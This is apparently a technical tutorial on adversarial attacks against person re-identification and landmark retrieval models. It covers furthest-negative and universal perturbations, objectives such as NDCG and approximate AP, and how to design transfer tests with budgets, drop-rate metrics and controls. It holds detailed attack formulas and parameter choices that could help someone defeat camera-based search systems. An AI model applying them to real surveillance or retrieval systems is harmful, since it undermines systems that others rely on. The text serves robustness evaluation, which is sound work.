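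| DenseNet-121 | 89.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Mudeep (Inception-v3) | 73.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| AlignedReID | 91.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| PCB | 88.6% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| HACNN | 90.6% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 0.9% |

On AlignedReID the attack beats the better baseline by almost nine points. On the other five models the gain is less than 1.5 points, and on DenseNet-121 there is none. Nearly every attack works at this budget, so white-box results are of little use for judging which is best.

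The generator is less effective at smaller budgets. It left AlignedReID with an mAP of 21.0% at a budget of 10, whereas the self-metric attack, which optimises each query separately, left other undefended re-ID models with 2.53% or less at a budget of 5. The generator is fast because it needs only one pass per query, but the same network must produce a good perturbation for every query.

Large budgets also make attacks harder to evaluate, because random noise alone can lower accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' control experiment, uniform random noise at random positions with a budget of 40 cut AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy from 91.8% to 51.1%. A tester who uses visible perturbations should run the same control to separate the attack's effect from damage that any noise would cause.

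### Pushing away from a single photograph

A simpler objective needs just one reference image. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) attack the distance between a trained network's embeddings instead of its training loss. For two images of the same person, they take signed steps that increase the squared distance. Reversing the sign pulls together the embeddings of images of two different people, so that a search for one person returns the other.

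Bai and colleagues perturb the gallery images and leave the query clean, which makes their results hard to compare with those of query attacks. Each correct match gets its own perturbation, whereas a query attack has to move one image away from all its matches at once. On Market-1501, their attack with a budget of 5 reduced the mAP of a ResNet-50 from 77.52% to 0.367%. An attack on the class scores that used the same kind of steps reduced it to 52.93%. They explain that images of one person can cross a class boundary together and stay close to each other, so the ranking hardly changes.

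They also tested attacks that assume the wrong distance, using Euclidean distance and XQDA, which learns from data how to weight the differences between embeddings. Perturbations computed for either distance did less damage when the system ranked by the other. A mismatch in the distance can therefore weaken an attack even when the surrogate and target networks are identical.

The distance between two images is the same in both directions, so the objective can also be applied to queries. The attacker keeps a second photograph of the person in the query fixed and moves the query away from it. Bouniot and colleagues call such a fixed image a guide. A pushing guide shows the same person as the query, and a pulling guide shows someone else.

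### The furthest-negative attack

With a single guide, the direction of the attack depends heavily on which photograph the attacker has. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* introduces the furthest-negative attack, which uses several guides of both kinds.

The attacker starts with a set of images, sorted by person, and averages the embeddings of each person's images. The person whose average lies farthest from the clean query becomes the target. The attack then takes signed steps that increase

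S = Σ D(f, p) − Σ D(f, n)

where D is the distance, p runs over the images of the query's own person and n over those of the target person. The usual clipping follows each step.

The farthest person's images come at the end of the clean ranking, so moving the query towards them takes it away from its correct matches and into a region that contains other people's images, which a pure push cannot guarantee. A person who already looks similar would be easier to reach, but their images lie close to the correct matches, so the query may still have those matches near the top. In Bouniot and colleagues' tests, the farthest person was consistently a better target than a random one.

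Pushing does most of the work at first. When they ran the two parts separately on the classification model, pulling became more effective than pushing only at budgets of 5 and above. The combination beat both at every budget. The table gives mAP under Euclidean ranking, after 15 steps with a budget of 5:

| Dataset and model | Clean | One pushing guide | Self-metric | Furthest-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
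| Market-1501, classification | 76.02% | 3.20% | 2.34% | 0.53% |
| Market-1501, triplet | 67.72% | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| DukeMTMC, classification | 64.85% | 3.66% | 2.53% | 0.29% |
| DukeMTMC, triplet | 60.83% | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

The furthest-negative attack is the strongest in every row, but all three make these systems useless. Under cosine ranking, none leaves an mAP above 0.32%. The extra images add little computation time. Attacking and evaluating all the Market-1501 queries took 310 seconds, compared with 250 for the self-metric attack.

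The difference matters more on a model that resists attack. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense* reports results for a ResNet-50 defended by adversarial training, which means it learned from perturbed images as well as clean ones. Its clean mAP on Market-1501 is 69.69%. With a budget of 8, the self-metric attack lowers this to 22.85%, the metric attack to 17.97% and the furthest-negative attack to 8.57%. All three lower the undefended network's mAP to 1.25% or less. A tester who ran only the self-metric attack on the defended model would overestimate its robustness, since that attack leaves more than twice the mAP that the furthest-negative attack does.

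### What the attacker has to know

The stronger attacks also require the attacker to know more. All the attacks below use the model's gradients, but they differ in what else they need.

| Attack | Other images | Identity labels | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-metric | None | None | For each query |
| One pushing guide | A second photograph of the person | For that photograph | For each query |
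| Furthest-negative | Several of the person and of others | For all of them | For each query |
| Mis-ranking generator | A training set | For the whole training set | During training only |

Bouniot and colleagues point out that pictures of other people are easy to find, while a second picture of the person in the query, which could serve as a pushing guide, may be difficult or impossible to get. People who want to hide their own photographs from a search have plenty of pushing guides, but someone with a single camera image of a stranger has none. In a dataset like VIPeR, which has two images per person, the only other photograph of the person is the correct match itself.

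The furthest-negative attack can still run with the clean query as its only pushing guide, since Bouniot and colleagues' algorithm already includes the query among the pushing guides. An attacker could take the pulling guides from any collection sorted by person. These give the attack a direction at the first step, so it would not need a random start.

The generator needs labels only during training. It is trained on one set of people and then perturbs queries of people outside that set, for whom the attacker needs neither labels nor further images. Its white-box results therefore already show transfer to new identities, though not to a new dataset or model.

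In a robustness test the labels are usually available anyway, and the tester has to decide which attacker to imitate. The source of the reference images also matters. Bouniot and colleagues took theirs, the guides, from the query set of each benchmark, which shows the same people as the gallery. The person the attack pulls a query towards is therefore certain to have gallery images near where the query is heading. With a different gallery, the query could end up in a region with no images. To test whether an attack still works on a new gallery, a tester should draw the reference images from people who appear in neither gallery.

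## One perturbation for every query

All the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each query. A universal perturbation is a single pixel pattern, δ, that the attacker computes once and then adds to any query. Adding it takes no further gradients or optimisation, so the attacker can use it even on pictures they have never seen.

Researchers first found universal perturbations for classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the original method, which goes through a set of images and checks whether the current pattern changes each image's class. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that moves the image across a decision boundary, adds this to the pattern and brings the result back within the size limit. One pattern can change the class of many images because the boundaries near different images have related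 shapes. Retrieval has no decision boundary, so the attacker needs another measure of success.

### Clusters in place of a gallery

Li and colleagues measure success by the order of reference images. Comparing each training image with a whole gallery at every step would be slow, so they group the references in advance with k-means clustering. K-means starts with k centres, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group. They run it on 6,403 validation images from SfM-30k.

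The distances from a training image to the cluster centres then give a rough ranked list, with the image's own cluster at the top and the farthest cluster at the bottom. References drawn from the clusters stand in for gallery images at those positions. (Li and colleagues call the cluster centres "landmarks", which has nothing to do with the buildings in the photographs.)

Nobody has to label the images, but the clusters reflect the embeddings of the model under attack. If that model places two photographs of the same church far apart, they fall into different clusters and count as a mismatch. The attack therefore disrupts the model's ranking, whether or not that ranking was correct.

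### The update

The pattern starts at zero. For each of 1,691 query images from SfM-30k, the attack adds the current pattern to the image, computes the gradient of an objective L with respect to the pattern, and makes two updates:

g ← μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δ ← min( ε, max( −ε, δ − α·sign(g) ) )

Here g is the momentum (a running sum of past gradients), μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and α is the step size. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every image a similar influence on g. Momentum helps because a step that works for one image may hurt with the next. Directions that many images share add up in g, while the others tend to cancel out.

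The second formula clips the pattern to the budget. Once a pixel has reached +ε, clipping undoes any further upward step. When too many pixels reach their limits, the pattern "saturates" and most updates have no effect. Li and colleagues then halve the whole pattern, which keeps its shape but lets every pixel change in either direction again. They don't say what share of pixels triggers the halving. Chaubey and colleagues define a saturation rate, the proportion of pixels at the limit, which a tester could use to decide when to halve.

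(The published update adds the signed step, although the text speaks of minimising the losses. The same slip appears in the re-ID attack described below. Anyone who implements either attack should check that the loss falls over the first few steps.)

### Label-wise and pair-wise objectives

The label-wise objective is Li and colleagues' baseline. They train a classifier that treats each cluster as a class and then minimise

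L = max( 0, Z_t − max Z_i )

where Z_t is the perturbed image's score for its original cluster t, and i runs over the other clusters. The loss reaches zero as soon as any other cluster has the higher score. From then on the image contributes nothing to the pattern, even if its matches are still near the top of the ranking.

The pair-wise objective is a reversed triplet loss, much like Wang and colleagues' mis-ranking loss:

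L = Σ max( 0, m + d(f′, r_far) − d(f′, r_near) )

where f′ is the embedding of the perturbed image, d is the distance, m is a margin, r_near is a reference from the image's own cluster and r_far one from the farthest cluster. Wang and colleagues choose the two reference images by searching a labelled batch, whereas here the clusters decide.

### The list-wise objective and NDCG

The list-wise objective uses references from the whole ranking. Its aim is to reverse the clean order, and it measures progress with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard score for ranked lists. Each item has a grade y, which is higher the closer to the top the item should be. An item at position i contributes

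(2^y − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The sum of these contributions is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, which is at most 1.

Suppose a clean query returns four references in the order A, B, C, D. D should come first in the reversed order, so it gets the highest grade.

| Reference | Clean position | Grade y | Gain 2^y − 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
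| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.631 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.500 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3.015 |

The contributions add up to 5.146. The reversed order, D, C, B, A, would give 9.393, so the clean ranking has an NDCG of 0.548. If A and D swap places, D contributes 7 instead of 3.015, and NDCG rises by 0.424 to 0.972. Swapping B and C instead raises it by only 0.028.

NDCG itself has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until two references swap places and then jumps. Li and colleagues therefore use the distances, which change smoothly, and weight each pair of references by the effect that swapping them would have. Let a be the reference that should come first in the reversed order and b the other. The attack takes steps that reduce d(f′, a) − d(f′, b), with the weight

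w = |ΔNDCG| / ( 1 + exp( d(f′, b) − d(f′, a) ) )

where ΔNDCG is the change from the swap. (The printed gradient formula has the same reference in both distance terms, which would make every contribution zero.)

If A is at a distance of 0.4 from the query and D at 1.2, their pair has a weight of 0.424 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.29. If B is at 0.6 and C at 0.9, their pair has a weight of 0.016, about 18 times smaller. Most of the difference comes from ΔNDCG. For embeddings of length 1, distances run from 0 to 2, so the exponential can only scale a weight by between 0.12 and 0.88.

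The pair with the largest weight is the nearest and farthest references, the kind of pair the pair-wise objective uses. In this short list, it accounts for just over half of the total ΔNDCG of all six pairs. The two objectives should therefore produce similar patterns, and Li and colleagues found that they did. The search results they saw were also similar under both objectives, often showing sculptures or oil paintings instead of the building in the query. With the label-wise pattern, the search returned pictures of dogs.

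### How much the objective matters

Li and colleagues crafted patterns for six models and tested each pattern on the model it came from. The models combine three backbones with two ways of pooling the last layer's feature maps into an embedding. MAC takes the maximum of each map. GeM, or generalised-mean pooling, takes a value between the average and the maximum. The table gives the mean drop rate for each objective:

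| Model | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47% | 44.35% | 48.33% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51% | 54.12% | 56.88% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80% | 66.94% | 67.96% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60% | 62.64% | 63.72% |
| ResNet101, MAC | 31.27% | 59.71% | 62.60% |
| ResNet101, GeM | 23.76% | 66.69% | 68.47% |

Each figure is the unweighted mean of 14 drop rates, seven for the Oxford photographs and seven for the Paris ones. Eight measure the drop in mAP, and six measure the drop in the share of correct images among the first ten results. The same photographs count several times in the average because they are scored under the original labels and under the Easy, Medium and Hard protocols.

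The list-wise objective beats the pair-wise one on all six models, but only by 1 to 4 points. A tester who wants a simple implementation loses little by using the pair-wise objective.

The gap between the label-wise and pair-wise patterns depends heavily on the network. The label-wise pattern is about 5 points behind on the two VGG-16 models and 43 points behind on ResNet101 with GeM. Li and colleagues note the exception for VGG-16 but don't explain it. Results on VGG-16 alone would have suggested that the choice of objective hardly matters.

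Using one pattern for all queries probably weakens the attack. ODFA removed at least 97% of the mAP on Oxford5k and Paris6k, probably from the same ResNet101 with GeM, since the clean scores match. But neither source gives its budget, so larger pixel changes may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues also omit the number of clusters and the margin, so a tester can't reproduce their figures from the text alone.

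### Random resizing

Landmark systems accept queries of many sizes, but a pattern has a fixed number of pixels. The attacker has to resize it to fit each query, which blurs or distorts its fine detail. To prepare the pattern for this, Li and colleagues resize the training image to a random width and height before each update, keeping its proportions roughly intact, and then resize the pattern to match.

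They tested several ranges of sizes, in pixels, on two models:

| Sizes in training | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 16.89% | 25.87% |
| 1024 only | 24.69% | 30.42% |
| 768 to 1024 | 39.21% | 42.08% |
| 512 to 1024 | 51.41% | 55.02% |
| 256 to 1024 | 56.88% | 63.72% |
| 128 to 1024 | 53.21% | 61.93% |

The attack is weakest at a fixed size of 362, the size at which the retrieval models were trained. Varying the size helps even among large sizes, as the range from 768 to 1024 beats 1024 alone by 12 to 15 points. The benefit starts to reverse below 256.

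The drop rates for 256 to 1024 match the list-wise column of the previous table, so the main results evidently used this setting. On AlexNet with GeM, random resizing adds 40 points to the list-wise attack's drop rate, while switching from the pair-wise to the list-wise objective adds less than 3. The list-wise pattern without resizing is even weaker than the label-wise pattern with it (16.89% against 43.51%). Comparing two universal attacks is therefore a poor way to judge their objectives unless both use the same resizing.

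### MUAP, a universal pattern for re-ID

Re-ID systems usually bring every crop to one size, so the problem of resizing largely disappears. Ding and colleagues use 256 × 128 pixels. They call their attack MUAP, for "more universal adversarial perturbation", because they want one pattern to work on other models as well as other images. (The journal version is *Beyond Universal Person Re-Identification Attack* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2021).) The objective has two parts:

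L = L_AP + λ·L_MI

The attack directly minimises L_AP, an approximation of average precision. It needs no clusters, but it does need identity labels to separate right images from wrong ones. Each image in a batch of 32 serves in turn as the query, with the others as its gallery. Only the query carries the pattern, and the gallery excludes the query's clean copy. Wang and colleagues' formula left both of these points unclear.

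True average precision, like NDCG, changes only when two images swap places. Ding and colleagues replace the ranks with a histogram of distances. For embeddings of length 1, they place b bin centres at equal intervals Δ between 0 and 2. An image at distance d counts towards the bin with centre c by

max( 0, 1 − |d − c| / Δ )

so each image divides its count between the two nearest bins. The precision at a bin, P_k, is the share of right images among everything counted up to and including that bin. If R_k is the count of right images in bin k and N is their total number, the loss is

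L_AP = (1/N) Σ P_k · R_k

In an example with five bins spaced 0.5 apart, one right image is at distance 0.6 and one wrong image is at 1.0. The right image counts 0.8 towards the bin at 0.5, where precision is 1, and 0.2 towards the bin at 1.0, where precision is 0.5. The loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the attack moves the right image to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.6, although the image still ranks first and its true average precision is still 1. The attack can therefore make progress before any rank changes.

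Minimising L_AP only requires the right images to come last. Li and colleagues' list-wise objective also rewards reversing the order of the wrong images, which has no effect on mAP.

### The model-insensitive term

L_MI doesn't involve the network at all:

L_MI = Σ (∂ₓq′)² + (∂ᵧq′)²

where q′ is the perturbed query, the sum runs over its pixels, and ∂ₓ and ∂ᵧ are the differences between neighbouring pixels across and down. The term penalises abrupt changes and so discourages fine-grained noise. It resembles total variation, a measure that engineers use to remove noise from images. Ding and colleagues reason that a pattern which keeps the image's statistics natural will depend less on the quirks of one network.

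They apply the term to the perturbed image and not to the pattern alone, and expanding the square shows what difference this makes. Write q for a clean training image. Averaged over all training images, each squared difference becomes

mean( (∂q)² ) + 2 · ∂δ · mean( ∂q ) + (∂δ)²

The attack can't change the first part, mean((∂q)²), which is the roughness of the clean images. The last part, (∂δ)², favours a smooth pattern. The middle part is lowest when the pattern's edges run opposite to those of the average training image. Pedestrian crops all show an upright person near the centre, so their average contains a blurred body outline. This fits Ding and colleagues' observation that every pattern they trained with the term had a body-like silhouette in the middle.

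Photographs of buildings don't share an outline like this. For landmark retrieval, the middle part would probably be close to zero, leaving a plain smoothness penalty. Ding and colleagues tested only re-ID, so it is unknown whether the term would help as much on landmarks.

### White-box results for MUAP

Ding and colleagues used a budget of 10, λ = 10 and 800 random training images. (The value of λ makes sense only together with the scale of the pixel values, because L_AP lies between 0 and 1 while L_MI sums over every pixel.) Their baseline pushes each query towards its least likely training class. The table gives the drop in mAP when the surrogate and the target are the same model:

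| Test set and backbone | Class baseline | L_AP alone | L_AP and L_MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC, ResNet50 | 84.38% | 98.49% | 92.14% |
| DukeMTMC, DenseNet121 | 81.96% | 98.87% | 96.44% |
| DukeMTMC, VGG16 | 89.03% | 98.93% | 96.87% |
| DukeMTMC, SENet154 | 77.47% | 97.27% | 93.60% |
| DukeMTMC, ShuffleNet | 85.70% | 98.94% | 93.44% |
| Market-1501, ResNet50 | 89.78% | 99.39% | 93.16% |
| Market-1501, DenseNet121 | 83.53% | 99.36% | 98.48% |
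| Market-1501, VGG16 | 95.78% | 99.42% | 98.89% |
| Market-1501, SENet154 | 85.69% | 98.95% | 97.82% |
| Market-1501, ShuffleNet | 95.52% | 99.75% | 98.86% |

Ding and colleagues also call these figures mean drop rates, but each is a single drop in mAP on one test set, so they are not comparable with Li and colleagues' averages of 14.

L_AP alone destroys the ranking on every backbone. The pattern also works on new identities, since the test queries show people outside the training set. Adding L_MI weakens the attack by 0.5 to 6.4 points but improves its transfer to other backbones. The weakening is easy to miss because the mAP scores Ding and colleagues list for these models before and after the attack come from L_AP alone. For ResNet50 on Market-1501, they list a fall from 85.32% to 0.52%, whereas the full objective's relative drop of 93.16% would leave about 5.8%.

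Chaubey and colleagues observe that universal patterns fool classifiers much less often than perturbations made for individual images. The gap is small in white-box re-ID. Bouniot and colleagues' self-metric attack reduced a ResNet-50's mAP on Market-1501 to 0.26%, close to the 0.52% for the universal perturbation, but with half the budget. Part of the reason may be that pedestrian crops are framed uniformly, so a fixed pattern always lands on roughly the same parts of the body.

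MUAP is somewhat less effective against re-ID models that use attention, which weights some image regions more than others. With patterns crafted on the target model itself, SA-reID lost 90.80% of its mAP on DukeMTMC and HACNN lost 83.16%, while the other four designs in the comparison lost at least 98.6%. But attention doesn't reliably protect a model, since Wang and colleagues' generator defeated HACNN at a budget of 16.

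On video, the smoothness term, L_MI, doesn't have the same drawback. Ding and colleagues added one pattern to every frame of the query clips in MARS, a re-ID dataset of short video tracks. L_AP alone removed between 85.12% and 98.22% of the mAP of five backbones. Adding L_MI made the reduction larger on all five, between 90.15% and 99.08%.

The same group later argued that adding a constant pattern limits the attack's strength, and replaced the addition with a polynomial form in *Polynomial universal adversarial perturbations for person re-identification* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020). According to the overview in *Three-in-One* (2024), other researchers have built universal perturbations for hash-based retrieval, which compares short binary codes instead of ordinary embeddings.

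## Setting up a transfer test

Most of the results so far come from white-box tests. A transfer test changes something, such as the model or the gallery, between crafting the query and ranking the gallery, then measures how much of the attack's effect remains. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and concluded that the lack of a standard framework for such tests may have biased comparisons between attacks.

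For retrieval, a workable order is:

1. Fix the budget.
2. Fix the surrogate model and the images for crafting the perturbation.
3. List everything that will differ at test time.
4. Score the clean queries on the target model.
5. Score the perturbed queries on the same model and gallery.
6. Run the controls.

### Fixing the budget

Wang and colleagues ran their mis-ranking generator against AlignedReID on Market-1501 at four budgets:

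| Budget | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.8% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Raising the budget from 10 to 16 lowers rank-1 by 23 points. That is almost as much as the 27-point gap between the worst and best losses compared at a budget of 16, which left rank-1 at 28.5% and 1.4%. A weaker attack can therefore look better than a stronger one if it has a larger budget.

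This makes it risky to compare figures across papers. Wang and colleagues use a budget of 16 by default, whereas Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, use 8. (Papers often write this as 8/255 because their code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1.)

Results at the two budgets can't be converted by a fixed factor either. In white-box tests by Zheng and colleagues, ODFA removed 87.6% of a ResNet-50's rank-1 score at a budget of 8 and 99.2% at 16. On PCB, a stronger re-ID model, it removed 34.7% and 63.3%. Doubling the budget increased the drop by 12 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 29 on PCB.

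Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the budget. On the ResNet-50, the basic iterative method reduced rank-1 to 28.12% at a budget of 8, compared with 38.75% for the fast-gradient sign method. At a budget of 16, the fast-gradient sign method was stronger, reducing rank-1 to 8.49% compared with 10.87% for the basic iterative method.

The only safe way to compare attacks is to rerun them all at the same budget, as Bian and colleagues did with the attacks competing with theirs. One of these, MetaAttack, also shifts the image's colours, but they left out the colour shift because the other attacks only add a perturbation.

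Attacks with the same budget can still differ in how visible they are. Bian and colleagues measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between clean and perturbed DukeMTMC images, where 1 means identical. At a budget of 8, the mis-ranking generator scored 0.951 and MetaAttack scored 0.838.

For classifiers and question-answering systems, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends a budget of 4 as the main test, because general distortion can inflate transfer results at larger budgets. In retrieval, attacks at this budget may be too weak to show much transfer. PCB still had a rank-1 accuracy of 82.33% when ODFA attacked it directly with a budget of 4. Reporting results at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 seems better than choosing one.

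### Fixing the surrogate and the crafting images

Bian and colleagues' attack, MTGA, is a generator that learns from three surrogate models (IDE, PCB and a vision transformer), all trained on DukeMTMC. Its crafting images come from DukeMTMC, CUHK03 and MSMT17. They retrained the competing attacks on IDE and DukeMTMC alone, so a gap between those attacks and MTGA could come from the method or from MTGA's extra models and images.

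They therefore added a second, fairer comparison, in which three of the competitors also get all three models and datasets. Readers of such a table should check which version of a competitor a claimed improvement is measured against.

The attack also has to be developed without using the target. Bian and colleagues did not train the generator on Market-1501 or VIPeR images, but they chose settings for the attack, such as how much of the perturbation to erase at random during training, by comparing its success in two of their black-box tests. A real black-box attacker could not do this. The effect on their results may be small, since they found the attack fairly stable across several of these settings. A cleaner test would still tune the attack on one set of target models and report results on another.

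### Four changes at test time

"Transfer" can refer to four different changes. The table starts from a white-box test on Market-1501 with a ResNet-50 trained on the same dataset, and shows how to make each change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Gallery | Add MSMT17 pedestrians to the Market-1501 gallery |
| Query dataset | Perturb and submit MSMT17 queries instead |
| Target architecture | Rank with a DenseNet-121 trained on Market-1501 |
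| Target training data | Rank with a ResNet-50 trained on MSMT17 |

Ding and colleagues point out that the gallery has no counterpart in classification. It is also the easiest thing to change, because the tester can reuse the same perturbed files and model.

Changing the query dataset always changes the gallery too, since the gallery must contain the correct matches. To separate the effects of the two changes, a tester could merge both datasets into one gallery and search it with both sets of queries.

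A new query dataset tests whether a universal pattern or a trained generator works on kinds of images that were not used to create it. An attack that optimises each query separately is run again on the new images, so its success there is little evidence of transfer.

Papers often use one name for several of these changes. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines "cross-dataset" as transfer between models trained on different datasets, which changes only the target's training data. Wang and colleagues give a similar definition for re-ID, but their experiments also take the queries and gallery from the new dataset. Bian and colleagues' definition explicitly changes both the queries and the target's training data.

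The term "cross-model" can be just as vague. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models from four families of neural networks. Earlier work had often overestimated transfer because it mostly tested between convolutional networks, which share some design biases. The ranking of the attacks also changed in the wider test. A re-ID test should therefore list its convolutional and transformer targets separately.

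### The six settings of Bian and colleagues

Bian and colleagues combine the changes into six settings. In the cases below, the surrogate is an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC, and the new architecture is LSRO, which uses a DenseNet backbone. The gallery always comes from the same dataset as the queries.

| Setting | Queries | Target model | New query dataset | New architecture | New training data | Cross-test |
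|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | Market-1501 | IDE, trained on Market-1501 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cross-dataset and test | VIPeR | IDE, trained on Market-1501 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-model | DukeMTMC | LSRO, trained on DukeMTMC | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cross-model and test | DukeMTMC | LSRO, trained on Market-1501 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-model and dataset | Market-1501 | LSRO, trained on Market-1501 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
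| Cross-model, dataset and test | VIPeR | LSRO, trained on Market-1501 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Cross-test" means that the queries come from a different dataset than the target's training images, regardless of the surrogate. This mismatch makes the target's retrieval worse even without an attack.

The cross-model setting is the only one that changes just one factor. If an attack fails in the cross-dataset setting, the cause could be the new queries, the new gallery or the target's new training data. Two more runs would help separate these causes. The first submits Market-1501 queries to the original IDE model trained on DukeMTMC, and the second submits DukeMTMC queries to the IDE model trained on Market-1501. Both runs use only models and datasets already in the table.

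A new architecture in these settings can have the same type of backbone as a surrogate. Bian and colleagues test eight unseen models, of which two, TransReID and PAT, are vision transformers, like one of the three surrogates. A third, BOT, uses a ResNet, as IDE does. An average over the eight therefore mixes familiar and unfamiliar backbones.

### Scoring the clean and perturbed queries

The tester needs a new clean score for each combination of queries, gallery and target model. Across the six settings, the average clean mAP of Bian and colleagues' models ranges from 21.6% to 77.6%. The lowest average comes from DukeMTMC queries on models trained on Market-1501, where one model, MuDeep, scores only 4.5%. MuDeep's ranking in that setting is nearly useless even before the attack, so a drop rate would measure the loss of very little.

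*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids unequal starting points by testing only inputs that every system gets right before the attack. A retrieval test could do the same by keeping only the queries for which every target model returns a correct first result, so that all models start with a rank-1 of 100%. However, this removes the hard queries, and in a cross-test setting it might remove most of the queries, so results on the full query set should remain the main ones reported.

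If the tester saves the average precision of each clean and perturbed query, not only the final mAP, they can compute confidence intervals and scores for any subset of queries without running the models again.

### Two meanings of "mean drop rate"

Papers often summarise a transfer test in one number, the mean drop rate. Li and colleagues compute a drop rate for each score and then average them. Bian and colleagues average the clean mAP and the attacked mAP over all models, then compute one drop rate from the two averages.

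Suppose an attack lowers one model's mAP from 80% to 20% and another's from 20% to 15%. The drop rates are 75% and 25%, which average to 50%. If we average the mAPs first, the mean falls from 50% to 17.5%, a drop of 65%.

If mᵢ is a model's clean mAP and aᵢ its mAP under attack, the second method computes

mDR = Σ(mᵢ − aᵢ) / Σmᵢ

This equals the average of the models' drop rates, weighted by each model's share of the total clean mAP. In the example, the stronger model has a weight of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.2, so the average is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%.

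The choice of method can change which attack performs best. The table shows the results of both methods for Bian and colleagues' data in the cross-model and test setting. The middle column gives their published figures, and the last column averages the drop rates of the same eight models.

| Attack | Drop of the average mAP | Average of the drop rates |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 38.7% | 40.3% |
| Mis-ranking generator | 37.0% | 43.0% |
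| MTGA | 59.7% | 62.9% |

GAP beats the mis-ranking generator under the published method but loses to it under the other. The two vision transformers have much higher clean scores than the other six models in this setting, so they account for 51% of the weight in the published figures. The mis-ranking generator does well against most of the other six models but poorly against the transformers.

Both methods are valid. An average of drop rates gives every model equal weight, even one that hardly worked before the attack, while the drop in the average score mostly reflects the strongest models. Readers can compute both if a paper lists every model's clean and attacked scores.

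### Controls

Each control in this table rules out a different mistake.

| Control | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the same budget | Counting damage that any noise would do as the attack's success |
| White-box score on the surrogate | Mistaking a broken attack for a robust target |
| Perturbed images saved as 8-bit files | Relying on pixel values that no ordinary image file can hold |
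| An untouched gallery | Perturbing the stored images by accident |
| Repeated seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for a better attack |
| Confidence interval over queries | Reading meaning into a difference that a few queries could reverse |

**Random noise.** In the noise control by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, uniform noise at a budget of 40 lowered rank-1 from 91.8% to 51.1%, and their learned noise lowered it to 39.7%. Random noise could therefore account for about 41 of the 52 points that the attack removed.

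This experiment seems to have changed only part of each image, because learned noise over the full image reduces rank-1 to 0.0% at that budget. Uniform noise would probably do more harm over the full image than it did here.

The type of noise matters too. Gaussian noise in the same test left rank-1 at 81.9%. Adding +ε or −ε to each pixel at random would be a stricter control than either, because attacks with signed steps push many pixels to the limit, whereas uniform noise between −ε and +ε has a typical (root-mean-square) size of only 0.58ε.

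Li and colleagues ran a subtler control for their universal pattern by using the same optimisation to craft one on an untrained network with random weights. The mean drop rate was 5.53% on AlexNet with GeM pooling and 1.66% on VGG-16 with GeM, compared with 56.88% and 63.72% for patterns crafted on the trained models. Nearly all the damage in their white-box tests must therefore come from what the networks have learned.

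**White-box score.** If an attack stalls on the surrogate, as ODFA probably did in Bouniot and colleagues' comparison, any second model will also look almost perfectly robust. A tester should therefore report the performance drop on the surrogate, for the same queries, next to every transfer result. Bian and colleagues' tables cover the six black-box settings but omit the white-box drop.

**8-bit files.** Common image formats store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while attack code usually works with fractions. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) therefore measured transfer only on valid images in the 0–255 range. Saving an image rounds every value, which shifts it by up to half a unit and erases any change smaller than that. This rounding matters more when the budget ε is 2 than when it is 16. It can also push a change over the budget if ε isn't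 a whole number on the 0–255 scale. For example, a limit of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale is 7.65 units, so a change of 7.6 exceeds it when rounded to 8.

The simplest procedure is to save every perturbed query as a PNG file, reload it, check the largest pixel change and then compute the embedding. JPEG is unsuitable because its compression can weaken a perturbation. Bian and colleagues test JPEG compression separately, as a defence.

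**Untouched gallery.** Evaluation scripts often load queries and gallery images with the same function, so code meant to perturb the queries can easily perturb the gallery too. A universal perturbation could then move query and gallery embeddings in similar directions, which might hide much of the damage. Computing the gallery embeddings once from clean images, and using the same saved file for clean and perturbed queries, prevents this.

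Repeating an attack with different seeds shows how much its results depend on chance, which enters through a random starting point, the order of the training images or a generator's initial weights. An attack that optimises each query only needs to be run again with another seed. A generator needs retraining, and MTGA takes 11.2 hours to train, so five seeds would take more than two days on the same hardware. Bian and colleagues give one figure per attack and setting, with no measure of spread. In one setting, two of the attacks they trained on all three surrogates differ by 0.1 points, a gap that another seed could easily reverse.

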